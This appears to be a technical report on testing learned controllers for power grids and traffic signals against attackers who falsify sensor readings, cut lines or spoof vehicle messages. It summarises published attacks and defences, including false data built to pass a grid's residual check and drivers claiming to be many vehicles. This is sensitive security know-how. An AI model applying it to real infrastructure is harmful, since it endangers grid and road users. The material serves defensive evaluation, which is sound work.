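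A simple controller shows why the second term matters. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, and in this example it must not fall below 0.95. The controller raises the voltage whenever it reads a value below 0.97. The true voltage starts at 0.96 and falls by 0.005 a step if the controller does nothing. The attacker can change each reading by up to 0.02 and raises every reading by that full amount.

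| Step | True voltage | Reported voltage | Controller's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.980 | None |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.975 | None |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.970 | None |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.965 | Raises the voltage |

With correct readings, the controller would have acted at step 0. Instead it acts when the true voltage is 0.945, below the limit. If just the first report had been false, the controller would have read 0.955 at step 1 and acted in time. With two false reports, it would have acted at 0.950, which is on the limit, so the harm requires three false reports in a row.

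Suppose the reward is −1 for a step that takes the voltage below 0.95 and 0 otherwise, γ is 0.99, and the controller's action restores the voltage in one step. At a true voltage of 0.950, a false report leads to 0.945, so V = −1. At 0.955, the same harm is one step further off, so V = 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99. At 0.960, V = 0.99 × (−0.99) ≈ −0.98. Without an attacker, all three values are 0. A search that counted only the damage in the next step would rate the first false report, at 0.960, as harmless, because the voltage stays within its limits in that step whether or not the controller acts.

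Testing with random errors would not reveal the problem either. If each error were drawn evenly from between −0.02 and 0.02, the controller would have a one in four chance of failing to act at 0.960 and a one in eight chance at 0.955. It would also stay idle at 0.950 only if the error were the full 0.02, which has essentially no chance of happening. A tester could run any number of random trials and conclude that the controller always keeps the voltage at or above 0.95.

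A program that looks for sudden jumps might not help. Because the offset is constant, the reported voltage falls by 0.005 a step, as the true voltage does. The only unusual change would be when the false reports began.

This controller is a fixed rule with no neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, a policy stored as a simple table for crossing a grid of squares. An attacker who can misreport the policy's position by one square can make it walk into a trap repeatedly. Replacing a neural network with a simpler rule would therefore not remove the need for these tests.

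### The best attack is itself a learning problem

Working backwards by hand is possible with four voltages, but not with the thousands of readings and possible states of a real grid. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues provides a way around this. If the policy is fixed, finding the best attack on it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the roles rearranged:

| In the learning problem | For the controller | For the attacker |
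|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The reported state | The true state |
| What it chooses | An action, such as raising the voltage | A false report within the budget |
| What it earns | The reward | The same reward with the sign reversed |
| What surrounds it | The physical system | The physical system and the controller |

The policy's weights don't change, so the controller is as predictable to the attacker as any other part of the system. The next true state depends only on the current true state and the false report, as a Markov decision process requires. The algorithms that trained the controller can therefore also train a second network, an adversary, to defeat it.

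Training such an adversary does not require knowing the policy's weights. It only requires running the controller many times and recording the true states and rewards, which a tester with a simulator can do easily. An outside attacker would need a copy of the controller to practise on, because thousands of failed attempts on a live system would attract attention.

In principle, training finds the worst-case attack, but in practice it may stop at one that is merely good, which is why Zhang and colleagues (2021) put "optimal" in quotation marks. An attack can show that a controller fails within a given budget, but the controller may still be unsafe if no such attack is found.

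### From random noise to a trained adversary

Testers can search for harmful inputs in several ways. Adding random noise takes the least effort, but it can miss a serious weakness completely, as the voltage example shows.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the policy's weights to choose a direction. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing DRL policies, gives it as

õ = o + ε · sign(∇L).

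Here o is the true observation, õ is the false one, and L measures how badly the policy acts. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each reading would increase L. The method moves every reading by the full budget ε in the harmful direction. This finds the worst input for a weighted sum, but with a neural network, a direction that is harmful at first may not be at the full distance.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the direction after each one and pulling the result back whenever it goes outside the budget. The outcome can depend on where the search begins. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested this on policies that guide four agents across a small grid. Repeating each PGD search from five random starting points and keeping the worst result lowered the policies' success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points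 compared with using one starting point.

An attack's objective can greatly affect how much damage it does, because a large change in a robot's action can be harmless while a small one can make it fall. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a policy that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. It earned a reward of about 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 under random noise. An attack that pushed the robot's actions as far as possible from the normal ones left the reward at 4,469, barely lower than under noise. Another attack with the same budget pushed the robot towards actions with low estimated returns, and the reward fell to 914.

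An attacker may also want to falsify as few readings as possible. In 2017, Lin and others designed attacks that act only at selected moments, including some that steer a policy step by step into a chosen state. Such an attack cannot do more harm than the best attack that can act at every step, but it can be harder to notice. In the voltage example, three false reports were enough if they came just as the voltage approached its limit.

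Trained adversaries plan ahead, and in most of the published comparisons they did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary that chooses the false readings directly. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the adversary into two parts. One learns which way to push the policy's behaviour at each moment, and the other uses the policy's weights to calculate false readings that push it that way. This makes the learning easier, because a policy usually has far fewer possible actions than readings, but the attacker needs white-box access.

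The two papers tested policies for simulated robots that earn rewards for running forward. The HalfCheetah robot has 17 readings and the Ant robot has 111. The table gives the average reward under each attack, with the same budget for every attack. Its last column is for an Ant policy trained to resist false inputs.

| Attack | HalfCheetah | Ant | Ant, trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 5,687 | 4,292 |
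| Random noise | 5,486 | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Largest change in action | 1,836 | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Lowest estimated return | 489 | 268 | 3,412 |
| Trained adversary, Zhang and colleagues | −660 | −872 | 2,511 |
| Trained adversary, Sun and colleagues | −356 | −2,580 | −1,296 |

A negative reward can mean that the robot ran backwards. The simpler trained adversary did more damage to HalfCheetah than the more elaborate one, so the attacks do not always rank in the same order of strength.

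### How weak tests flatter a controller

The last column shows that a weak test can make a vulnerable policy look robust. The resistant Ant policy scored no worse under random noise than without an attack, and it kept more than half its reward under the strongest attack known at the time. But it failed completely when Sun and colleagues attacked it with a better method and no larger budget.

Even a trained adversary can be a weak test. On Atari games, where the observations are images with thousands of pixels, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that Zhang and colleagues' method learned almost nothing in the training time allowed. A Pong policy scored 21 points without an attack and 20 under that method. A simple attack that made the policy's preferred action less likely lowered the score to −10, and Sun and colleagues' own attack lowered it to −21, the lowest possible score. Testers should therefore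 check that an adversary has learned to do harm before treating its failure as evidence that the controller is robust.

A defence can also obscure the gradients that an attack follows. Some attacks choose perturbations using the Q-values estimated during training. If those estimates are poor, or respond misleadingly to small changes, the search goes in the wrong direction and the policy appears to resist the attack. This is one reason to include attacks that do not use gradients.

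Standard software doesn't solve the problem. The version of *RoAd-RL* described in June 2026 offers three gradient-based attacks and no trained adversary. The attacks are FGSM, PGD and a method that alters only the most influential readings, by default two at each step. The third may be closer to what an intruder with access to a few sensors could do, but it doesn't take later steps into account.

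Results also vary between training runs. For their 2021 comparison of training methods, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies in each setting, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. They used hundreds of adversaries per policy to find the worst case. The median is a fair way to compare training methods, but an authority approves one set of weights. The authority therefore needs that policy's lowest score under any attack tried, and a new test if the operator retrains it.

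### Rating how exposed a controller is

Tests on simulated robots and games can show which search methods are strong, but not how much harm a misled controller would do in real use. That harm also depends on the installation. An authority can begin to assess it by asking four questions.

1. Who can alter the inputs? A radar sensor in a locked roadside cabinet, a radio message from a passing car and an outside weather feed are open to different people. The answer should cover how many readings one person could falsify together and by how much, since this sets the budget for the tests.

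2. How fast does a wrong action do harm? In the voltage example, the limit was broken three steps after the first false report. If the controller acted every five minutes, operators would have 15 minutes to notice. If it acted every second, they would have three seconds. Where one wrong action is enough to cause an accident, requiring the attacker to falsify several readings in a row gives no protection.

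3. What independent device stands in the way? It needs its own source of information as well as its own program. A relay that acted when its own sensor read less than 0.95 would respond as soon as the true voltage fell below the limit. If the relay used the same inflated reports as the controller, it would not respond until the true voltage was below 0.93.

4. How many sites share one policy? The same policy sets the speed limits at all 67 gantries near Nashville, and a car maker could install one policy in an entire fleet. An attacker who obtained a single unit could study it at leisure and then use the same false inputs against the others. A failure that is tolerable at one junction or substation could be much more serious if it happened at hundreds of them at once.

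## Testing power grid controllers

Researchers have tested learned controllers on four main grid tasks. Voltage control keeps the voltage throughout a network near its normal value. Line switching changes how power lines connect so that none carries more power than it safely can. Frequency control matches generation to demand from second to second, because the grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Demand response shifts consumption to better times, for example by charging a battery when power is plentiful.

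The tests all ran in simulators, and what the attacker could change varied from one test to another.

### Voltage control on a local network

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a policy for the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard model of a local distribution grid. Once an hour, the policy reads the voltage at each bus and the latest equipment settings, then adjusts transformers, capacitors, batteries and the inverters of 20 solar installations. The reward penalizes poor voltages, frequent switching and wasted power.

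Voltages should stay within 5% of normal (0.95 to 1.05 per unit). Chung and Zhang falsified only the voltage readings, over 50 simulated days with 24 decisions each. They used FGSM, which alters the readings in one step, and PGD, which refines the alteration in 20 smaller steps.

| Attack | Average reward per day | Voltage violations | Violations per hour | False readings at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
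| None | −7.11 | 650 | 0.54 | – |
| FGSM | −23.34 | 3,000 | 2.50 | 92.1% |
| PGD | −19.96 | 5,437 | 4.53 | 43.9% |

FGSM reduced the reward more than PGD did but caused fewer voltage violations. Chung and Zhang attribute this to PGD following the policy's own value estimates more closely. PGD reduced the estimated return by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.93 for FGSM, and so steered the policy towards actions that left more voltages out of range.

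That explains why PGD caused more violations, but not why it reduced the reward less. The difference is probably because the reward also counts switching and wasted power. FGSM may have caused a lot of needless switching, or fewer but larger voltage errors, though Chung and Zhang do not break the reward down. An authority should ask for the number and size of the violations, because the reward alone would have made PGD look like the milder attack.

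Adversarial training removed most of the violations. A policy trained on readings altered by PGD had no violations under either attack, while one trained on readings altered by FGSM had none under FGSM but 257 under PGD. Without an attack, both policies earned slightly higher rewards (−6.73 and −6.88) than the original policy.

However, the original policy performed poorly even without an attack, breaking the voltage limits 650 times. Chung and Zhang also report that it learned more slowly than the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better training in general rather than resistance to false readings.

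The attacker could alter each reading by up to 0.1. Chung and Zhang do not state the unit, but they express voltages as fractions of the normal value, so 0.1 probably means 10% of normal, which is the full width of the acceptable band. A bus at 1.05 could then appear to be at 0.95, and the policy might raise a voltage that was already at its upper limit.

Errors this large at many buses at once might be easy to spot, but the simulation doesn't check for bad data. Chung and Zhang also did not train an adversary to plan its attack over the day. As with the Ant robot, the controller's success against simpler attacks does not show that it is safe within this budget.

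### False readings that agree with one another

Control centres do check their data. They use a state estimator, a program that finds the voltages and power flows that best fit all the meter readings. In a simplified linear form, the readings are

z = Hx + e,

where x is the true state of the grid, H describes how that state determines each reading, and e is the measurement error. The program chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the residual, the size of z − Hx̂, as small as possible. If the residual is still above a set threshold, at least one reading is probably wrong.

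Suppose 100 megawatts (MW) flow into a substation and leave on two lines carrying 60 and 40 MW, with a meter on each of the three lines. An attacker changes the reading of 60 to 70. The meters now show 100 MW coming in and 110 going out, which is impossible. The best estimate of the flows differs from each reading by about 3.3 MW, and a sufficiently strict test raises an alarm. But if the attacker also changes the incoming reading to 110, the estimate matches all three readings, so the residual is zero and the test raises no alarm.

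The same trick works on a whole grid. An attacker who wants the state to appear changed by c adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is the size of

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. Liu, Ning and Reiter described this weakness in 2009. To exploit it, the attacker has to know enough about the grid to work out H and must be able to falsify every meter that the pretended change would affect.

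FGSM and PGD do not require false readings to satisfy the grid's equations, so a residual test might reject many of the attacks they produce. An attacker whose false readings do satisfy them has fewer combinations to choose from, but the residual test does not limit the size of the errors. Tests of a learned control-centre policy should therefore include large false readings that are consistent with one another.

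The residual test also needs spare readings to compare. If the substation had meters only on its two outgoing lines, readings of 70 and 40 would look just as believable as 60 and 40.

Learned detectors can catch some attacks that pass the residual test, but *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) describes how a further small alteration can hide false data from them too. The paper proposes replacing the single detector with a varying pool of neural networks, which detected these attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy in simulation. Combining the pool with changes to the physical grid, which make an attacker's knowledge of H out of date, raised accuracy above 99%.

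### Frequency control

*Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems* (Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, 2026) tested learned frequency control on a simulated grid with nine generators in three areas. Each area has its own policy, which uses five numbers to adjust generator output. Two of these are sensor readings: the area's frequency and the power it exchanges with its neighbours.

Dini and colleagues added small random errors to these two readings in one area. The errors severely disturbed the frequency there and affected the other two areas. The disturbance continued for several seconds after the false readings stopped, because one of the policy's inputs is a running total of past errors.

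Random noise did far less damage in the earlier tests on games, perhaps partly because errors cancel out across thousands of pixels. With only two inputs, the errors will often push in the same direction by chance. Ordinary sensor noise can therefore come close to the worst case in a controller with few inputs, so random testing is more informative there than for a policy that reads images.

Dini and colleagues then retrained the policies for 100 episodes with errors calculated to lower the estimated return. The retrained policies kept the frequency much steadier when all three areas received false readings. But the errors in this test were again random, so it did not show how the policies would handle a deliberate attack. The paper presents the results only as plotted curves and does not compare the policies with a conventional controller.

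False data can disrupt any kind of frequency control, so tests of a DRL controller need a comparison with a conventional one. *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning for Attacking and Defending Load Frequency Control* (2023) used DRL to find attacks on load frequency control itself, combining false readings with the switching of electrical loads. In *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a learned policy that adjusts a conventional controller. Their attacker did not need the policy's weights.

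Subtle attacks may be more dangerous than large false readings. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) simulated attacks on a policy that controls voltage and frequency in a microgrid. Subtle manipulation significantly worsened control without triggering alerts from conventional monitoring. Large sensor errors left operators unable to see the state of the system, but they were easier to detect.

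### A battery in one building

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) attacks policies that charge and discharge a home battery. The policies use 31 inputs from a year of recorded data, including weather, electricity prices and the battery's charge. The paper reports electricity use as a fraction of what the same building uses without a learned controller, so a value of 0.88 means that the policy reduces electricity use by 12%.

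Changing the policy's decisions did not always do much harm. One kind of attack changed about 99% of the decisions but raised electricity use only from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93, because the policy often charged the battery only a little more or less than it should have. An attack that aimed for the worst possible action each time raised electricity use to 3.27, but it had to change the temperature readings by several degrees every hour, which would be obvious to anyone who looked.

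Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed an attack to make a policy charge when it would have discharged, and vice versa. They compared it with an ordinary PGD attack, using changes of up to 0.05 to inputs mostly scaled from 0 to 1. One policy could choose any charging rate, and the other was limited to 20 fixed levels.

| Policy and attack | Electricity use | Charging decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
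| Any rate, ordinary PGD | 1.02 | 27% |
| Any rate, reversal attack | 1.24 | 95.7% |
| Fixed levels, ordinary PGD | 0.89 | 4.2% |
| Fixed levels, reversal attack | 0.96 | 26.1% |

At 1.24, the building uses more electricity than it would with no learned controller. Limiting the available actions to fixed levels helped defend against the attack in this case. The policy with fixed levels still saved 4% under the same attack, and it performed about as well as the other policy when neither was attacked.

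The attack was less harmful when Broda-Milian and colleagues made it harder to detect. They cut the largest error to 0.03 and left the time and solar output unaltered. Electricity use then rose by 0.085 for the policy that could choose any rate and by 0.025 for the one with fixed levels. A statistical test could not distinguish the false readings from true ones, but it detected the attack when applied to the changes from one hour to the next. However, the researchers had a year of false readings and the true ones to compare them with, which an operator would not have.

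An attacker who trained a copy of the policy from recorded readings and actions needed errors of about 0.13 to wipe out the savings from the policy with fixed levels, and about 0.06 to wipe out those from the other policy. Random errors had no significant effect, even at 0.2.

Adversarial training made every attack less harmful here, but the trained policy used more electricity than the ordinary policy in normal operation, and still did under the weaker attacks. The training had no such drawback in Chung and Zhang's voltage tests. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not recommend it for a home, though they think it could make sense for a large storage plant.

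One battery cannot destabilize a grid, and Broda-Milian and colleagues did not simulate the wider network. They cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load could cause cascading failures with the right timing. No one has tested whether false readings could cause such failures through thousands of home batteries.

### What a learned policy adds to the risk

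False readings can also mislead a conventional controller, as in the earlier voltage example, so an authority needs to know whether a learned policy would do worse than the controller it replaces.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control of Islanded Inverter-based AC Microgrids*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán compared two conventional voltage controllers with two learned ones on a simulated microgrid with four generators. The attacker could alter voltage readings by up to 38 volts and frequency readings by up to 0.6 hertz. The researchers trained an adversary against each controller, then tested every controller against all four adversaries.

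| Controller | Largest voltage error, adversary trained on this controller | Largest voltage error, any adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, shares readings between generators | 0.166 | 0.169 |
| Conventional, uses local readings only | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Learned with PPO | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Learned with A2C, a related algorithm | 0.068 | 0.089 |

Both learned controllers did better than both conventional ones. Random false readings harmed the conventional controller that shares readings more than trained adversaries harmed the learned controllers. An attacker with access to two of the four generators could do almost as much harm as one with access to all four.

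The most harmful attack on each learned controller came from an adversary trained on a conventional controller. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the learned controllers' more random behaviour, which makes it harder for an adversary to learn from them. Testing the PPO controller against only the adversary trained on it would have suggested that the controller's voltage error stayed within the usual 5% limit, but the error reached 6.6% with the other adversaries.

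The comparison used only one small microgrid, and neither conventional controller was the best available defence. The version that uses only local readings came from a design meant to discard suspicious data from neighbours, but the microgrid had too few communication links for that design to work as intended. Still, the comparison shows that replacing a conventional controller with a learned one does not necessarily increase the danger from false readings.

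Most other studies leave this question open. Chung and Zhang did not test a conventional controller with their false voltages, and Dini and colleagues did not test one with their false frequencies. An authority could require any applicant to run such a test, since the applicant would already have the simulator and the attacks.

### Cutting lines instead of falsifying readings

Attackers can also change the grid itself. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to disconnect power lines. Its targets included the winning policies from two 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network contests. These policies rearrange connections at substations and adjust generators to prevent overloads. They receive accurate readings throughout the attack.

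The adversary could cut a line only once every 50 five-minute steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, and Pan and colleagues excluded any whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. The main tests used a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, and each ran for at most three days. The table gives the average time before a blackout or the end of the test, converted from steps to hours.

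| Lines disconnected | Winner of one contest | Winner of the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 hours | 72 hours |
| At random | 4.6 hours | 8.7 hours |
| By the trained adversary | 2.9 hours | 35 minutes |

In most runs, the trained adversary needed only one disconnection to cause a blackout. The results from random disconnections are also worrying. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single line, and by that standard the policies were too fragile for service even without an attack.

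Keeping a policy secret gave little protection. An adversary trained on one contest winner's policy also cut the running time of another team's policy from 451 steps to 98. Pan and colleagues suggest that the adversary had learned which lines are critical to the grid, not just the peculiarities of one policy. They did not test a conventional controller against the same outages, so the results do not show how much of the damage was due to the policies.

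Pan and colleagues then retrained one of the winners while the adversary cut lines. The retrained policy completed all ten three-day tests without a blackout when no lines were cut. Under attack, it lasted an average of 333 steps, or about 28 hours, while the original lasted 46 steps. A policy trained with random line cuts instead lasted only 24 steps against the trained adversary. The 333-step average may overstate the improvement, because Pan and colleagues do not report training a new adversary to defeat the retrained policy.

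Such policies are also vulnerable to false readings. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021) warn that small changes to the input data can drastically change switching decisions.

Recent work on dispatch, which means choosing how much each generator produces, also focuses on outages. Security-constrained dispatch must keep the grid within its limits after the loss of any one component, or any k components in the stricter "N-k" form. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) search for the worst combination of outages in each state of the grid and train a policy to respond in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*. *Real Time Resilient Power System Operation with Defender Attacker* trains a policy alongside an attacker that learns which outages do the most damage.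 It reports fewer limit violations and less unserved demand than conventional and DRL methods after the loss of one, two or three components on test grids with 30 and 118 buses.

These policies learn to respond to real outages. An operator would need separate tests to see how the policies respond to false reports of an outage, or to false readings that hide a real one.

### Attacks on real grids

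Well-known attacks on real grids have resembled line cutting more than adversarial inputs. In December 2015, intruders took control of systems at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to CERT Polska, the national incident response team, grid operators lost communication with the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. Neither attack depended on misleading a controller with false readings, but both show that attackers can reach equipment that sends readings and carries out commands.

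### How exposed each task is

The answers to the four exposure questions differ by task. The times in the table come from the simulations. The other entries describe typical arrangements, which an authority would have to check at the site.

| Task | Who could alter the inputs | How fast harm follows | Independent protection | Sites sharing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | Someone with access to local meters or their communications | Within a second in the microgrid; up to an hour before the next decision on the 123-bus network | Relays and inverters with their own voltage sensors | One network, or many if a supplier reuses the policy |
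| Line switching | An intruder in the control centre or at several substations | 35 minutes to a few hours | Relays that disconnect overloaded lines, which protects equipment but can spread an outage | Usually one control centre |
| Frequency control | Someone with access to the links from sensors to the control centre | Seconds | Relays that disconnect customers when their own sensors detect low frequency | One area, though a disturbance can spread to its neighbours |
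| Demand response | Someone who compromises home devices or the data service they use | Hours for one home; possibly much faster if many act together | The battery's own limits, which do not stop it charging at the wrong time | Potentially thousands of homes |

Frequency control and microgrid voltage control leave operators too little time to step in. For frequency control, Dini and colleagues also note that the links carrying sensor readings are less likely to be encrypted than those carrying commands to generators. A policy for either task would need automatic protection that does not rely on the same sensor readings.

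Demand response inputs may be the easiest to reach, since homeowners rarely secure their devices as well as a utility would. A wrong decision in one home does little harm, so tests should mainly establish how many batteries the same false weather forecast or price could affect at once. An authority could limit the total power that one policy controls.

Line switching gives operators more time, but a mistake can black out a region. The Jiangsu prototype runs on a five-minute cycle, which may leave time for a person to check its choices against readings the attacker has not altered.

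## Testing traffic signal controllers

A traffic signal may get its readings from passing cars, which belong to the public, whereas a utility owns most of the equipment that supplies a grid controller's readings. Most published attacks on learned signal controllers exploit the data from cars, and some of the most effective ones need almost no skill.

### How a signal learns about queues

Many signals detect traffic with cameras or wire loops in the road. Newer designs also use radio messages from vehicles, as Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control*. A device in each car broadcasts its position, speed, heading and acceleration ten times a second. A roadside unit with a range of about 300 metres collects the messages, and the controller uses them to estimate queues and arrival times.

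Outsiders have difficulty reaching loops and cameras because they would usually have to open the locked cabinet at the junction or get into the road authority's network. Wireless sensors are easier to reach. WIRED's *Dutch Hackers Found A Simple Way To Mess With Traffic Lights* (2020) describes an earlier attack by the security researcher Cesar Cerrudo, which worked by radio from up to a couple of thousand feet away. It still worked in San Francisco a year after he warned the manufacturers.

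Vehicle messages are the most vulnerable input because drivers can tamper with the transmitters in their own cars. Each message carries a digital signature that confirms it came from a registered device, but not that the position and speed it reports are true.

### False queues at the Cologne junction

In the attack by Saleh and colleagues, the attacker can add vehicles to the reported queues in the two lanes of one of the four roads into the junction, but can't hide real vehicles or alter the reports for other roads. The attacker doesn't know the policy's weights and sees only the traffic on that road and the current signal phase. The attacker uses these observations to train a copy of the policy, which correctly predicts the controller's choice 79% of the time.

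The table gives the average waiting time in seconds over eight simulated runs for each limit on how many fake vehicles the attacker may add per lane.

| Attacker | Up to 10 vehicles | Up to 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Invents a random number | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Uses a copy of the policy, sees one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Uses a copy of the policy, sees all four roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |
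| Knows nothing, always reports the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The attacker with no knowledge of the controller did at least as much harm as the one who had trained a copy of it. Both can only add vehicles, and adding more draws more green time, so the one with the copy mostly reports the maximum too. The copy still helps an attacker who wants to choose between disrupting traffic and gaining green time, or to falsify fewer reports.

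Knowing the weights gave an attacker almost no advantage. In a separate comparison with ten invented vehicles per lane, an attacker with the weights raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, and an attacker with a copy raised it to 16.4 seconds. The wait reached 56.4 seconds only when Saleh and colleagues let the attacker raise or lower all 16 numbers in the observation, which a driver on one road could not do.

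The false queues raised the attacker's road's share of green time from 46% to 66% with ten invented vehicles per lane, and to 72% with twenty. With ten per lane, the average wait on that road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three roads it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The extra delay did not come from time lost to yellow lights, because the signals changed phase less often. Since the attack saved drivers on the attacker's road only half a second on average, a saboteur would have more reason to use it at this junction than a driver in a hurry.

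The attack also worked at other traffic levels. Ten invented vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds with 20% less traffic, and from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds with 20% more.

Saleh and colleagues then attacked five more policies, trained in the same way from different random starting points. With ten invented vehicles per lane, the average wait under these policies rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The worst of the five reached 13.3 seconds, so the policy in the main tests was unusually vulnerable, but the attack worked on all five. The paper reports this check in its results section but still lists it as future work in its limitations.

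### What the attack exploits

These results suggest that the weakness lies more in the reporting channel than in the fine structure of the neural network. Ten invented vehicles change the input by 0.25 on the scale the Cologne policy uses, compared with 0.001 per pixel in the Atari attacks, and the attack requires no calculation. A policy that gives more green time to a road with ten extra cars in each lane is doing what its training rewarded, and its decision would often be right if the cars were real.

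The network's structure still has some effect. The same false reports harmed some policies more than others, and the 56-second result shows how much worse a policy can do when an attacker coordinates errors across all its inputs. But an attacker who can alter every report might also be able to send commands directly to the signals.

Even with the maximum false queues, the learned controller's average wait was about 10 seconds shorter than that of a conventional fixed-time plan, which averaged 38.9 seconds at the same junction. False reports cannot affect a fixed-time plan because it uses no reports. If this result were typical, an authority could accept the risk from false reports and still expect shorter waits with the learned controller.

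One baseline at one junction is not enough to establish that. A badly chosen fixed plan is easy to beat, so actuated signals would be a better comparison. The averages also don't show that drivers on the three other roads bore almost all of the added delay. A road authority might object to that even if the junction as a whole still performed well.

The attack also depends on how the junction counts vehicles. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker either controls the device that adds up a road's reports or can send messages under several false identities. They don't claim that one car with one valid certificate could be counted as ten.

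### Drivers who work together

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, studied drivers who each hold several certificates. Their simulation has 30 junctions from Monaco with DRL controllers and 493 vehicles. Thirty of the drivers collude to save time by lying, and each can claim to be up to ten vehicles. The researchers trained a policy for each colluding driver to choose how many vehicles to claim, and compared these policies with simple rules.

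| What the group reports | Group's average wait | Other drivers' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| A random number of vehicles | 3.1 s | 34.7 s |
| Always ten vehicles | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| A number chosen by trained policies | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

As at the Cologne junction, the attackers needed no special knowledge. Always claiming to be ten vehicles saved the group 94% as much time as the trained policies did. The figures for other drivers varied widely over the five runs, so the differences between the three attacks in that column are uncertain.

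The group had a stronger motive than the attacker in Cologne. Its members' average journey time fell from 83 to 69 seconds, while everyone else's rose from 122 to 138. The benefit to each member shrank as the group grew, because members increasingly competed for green lights at the same junctions.

Qu and colleagues recommend updating the signal policies often. They estimate that the trained attack would take at least a year of real driving to learn, so frequent updates could make it obsolete. But updates would not stop drivers from using the simpler tactic of always claiming to be ten vehicles, which requires no learning. Stricter certificates, which they also propose, are more promising because they would make it harder for one car to pose as many.

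### The same weakness without a neural network

Signals with no learned policy can be just as easy to deceive. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) attacked I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG uses conventional optimization to calculate signal timings from vehicle messages, and had reduced total delay by 26.6% in trials at real junctions in Arizona and California.

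The attacker has one car, parked nearby, that sends correctly signed messages with a false position and speed. In simulation, this increased total delay by up to 68.1%. If delay without I-SIG is 1, the system lowers it to 0.734, and the attack raises it to

0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234,

which is 23.4% worse than not having I-SIG at all.

A shortcut in I-SIG's design allows this. The roadside computer has only a few seconds for each calculation, so by default it plans two stages ahead. Each stage is a set of phases for one of the crossing roads. The program picks the plan with the shortest delay from those that leave the fewest vehicles waiting after the two stages. If a false vehicle appears to approach very slowly, the program may hold a light green until that vehicle is due to arrive, while real cars wait on the other road.

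Planning five stages ahead largely removes this problem if every car has a transmitter. If only some do, I-SIG estimates where the others are, and one false report can make it add a long queue of nonexistent cars to its estimate. Chen, Yin and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a real junction, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted there.

| Cars with transmitters | Extra delay, planning two stages ahead | Extra delay, planning five stages ahead |
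|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The largest increases in delay occurred because left-turning cars filled their lane and blocked the lanes beside it. In the worst period of one run, about 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. The paper cites an estimate that it will take 25 to 30 years for 95% of cars to have transmitters, and until then a road authority would be dealing with traffic in which only some cars have them.

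The attacker in that study could run a copy of I-SIG's software. Huang, Wong and colleagues replaced the copy with a simple model trained on 30 hours of simulated messages and signal timings. The model was so accurate that running the junction with it instead of I-SIG increased delay by only 1.5%. Attacks based on the model increased delay by 19% with one false vehicle and by 23% with up to ten.

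These figures may understate what such an attacker could do, because the attacks were designed to change the signal timings as much as possible, not to cause the longest delay. The largest change in a controller's output does not always do the most harm, and it did not for the walking robots.

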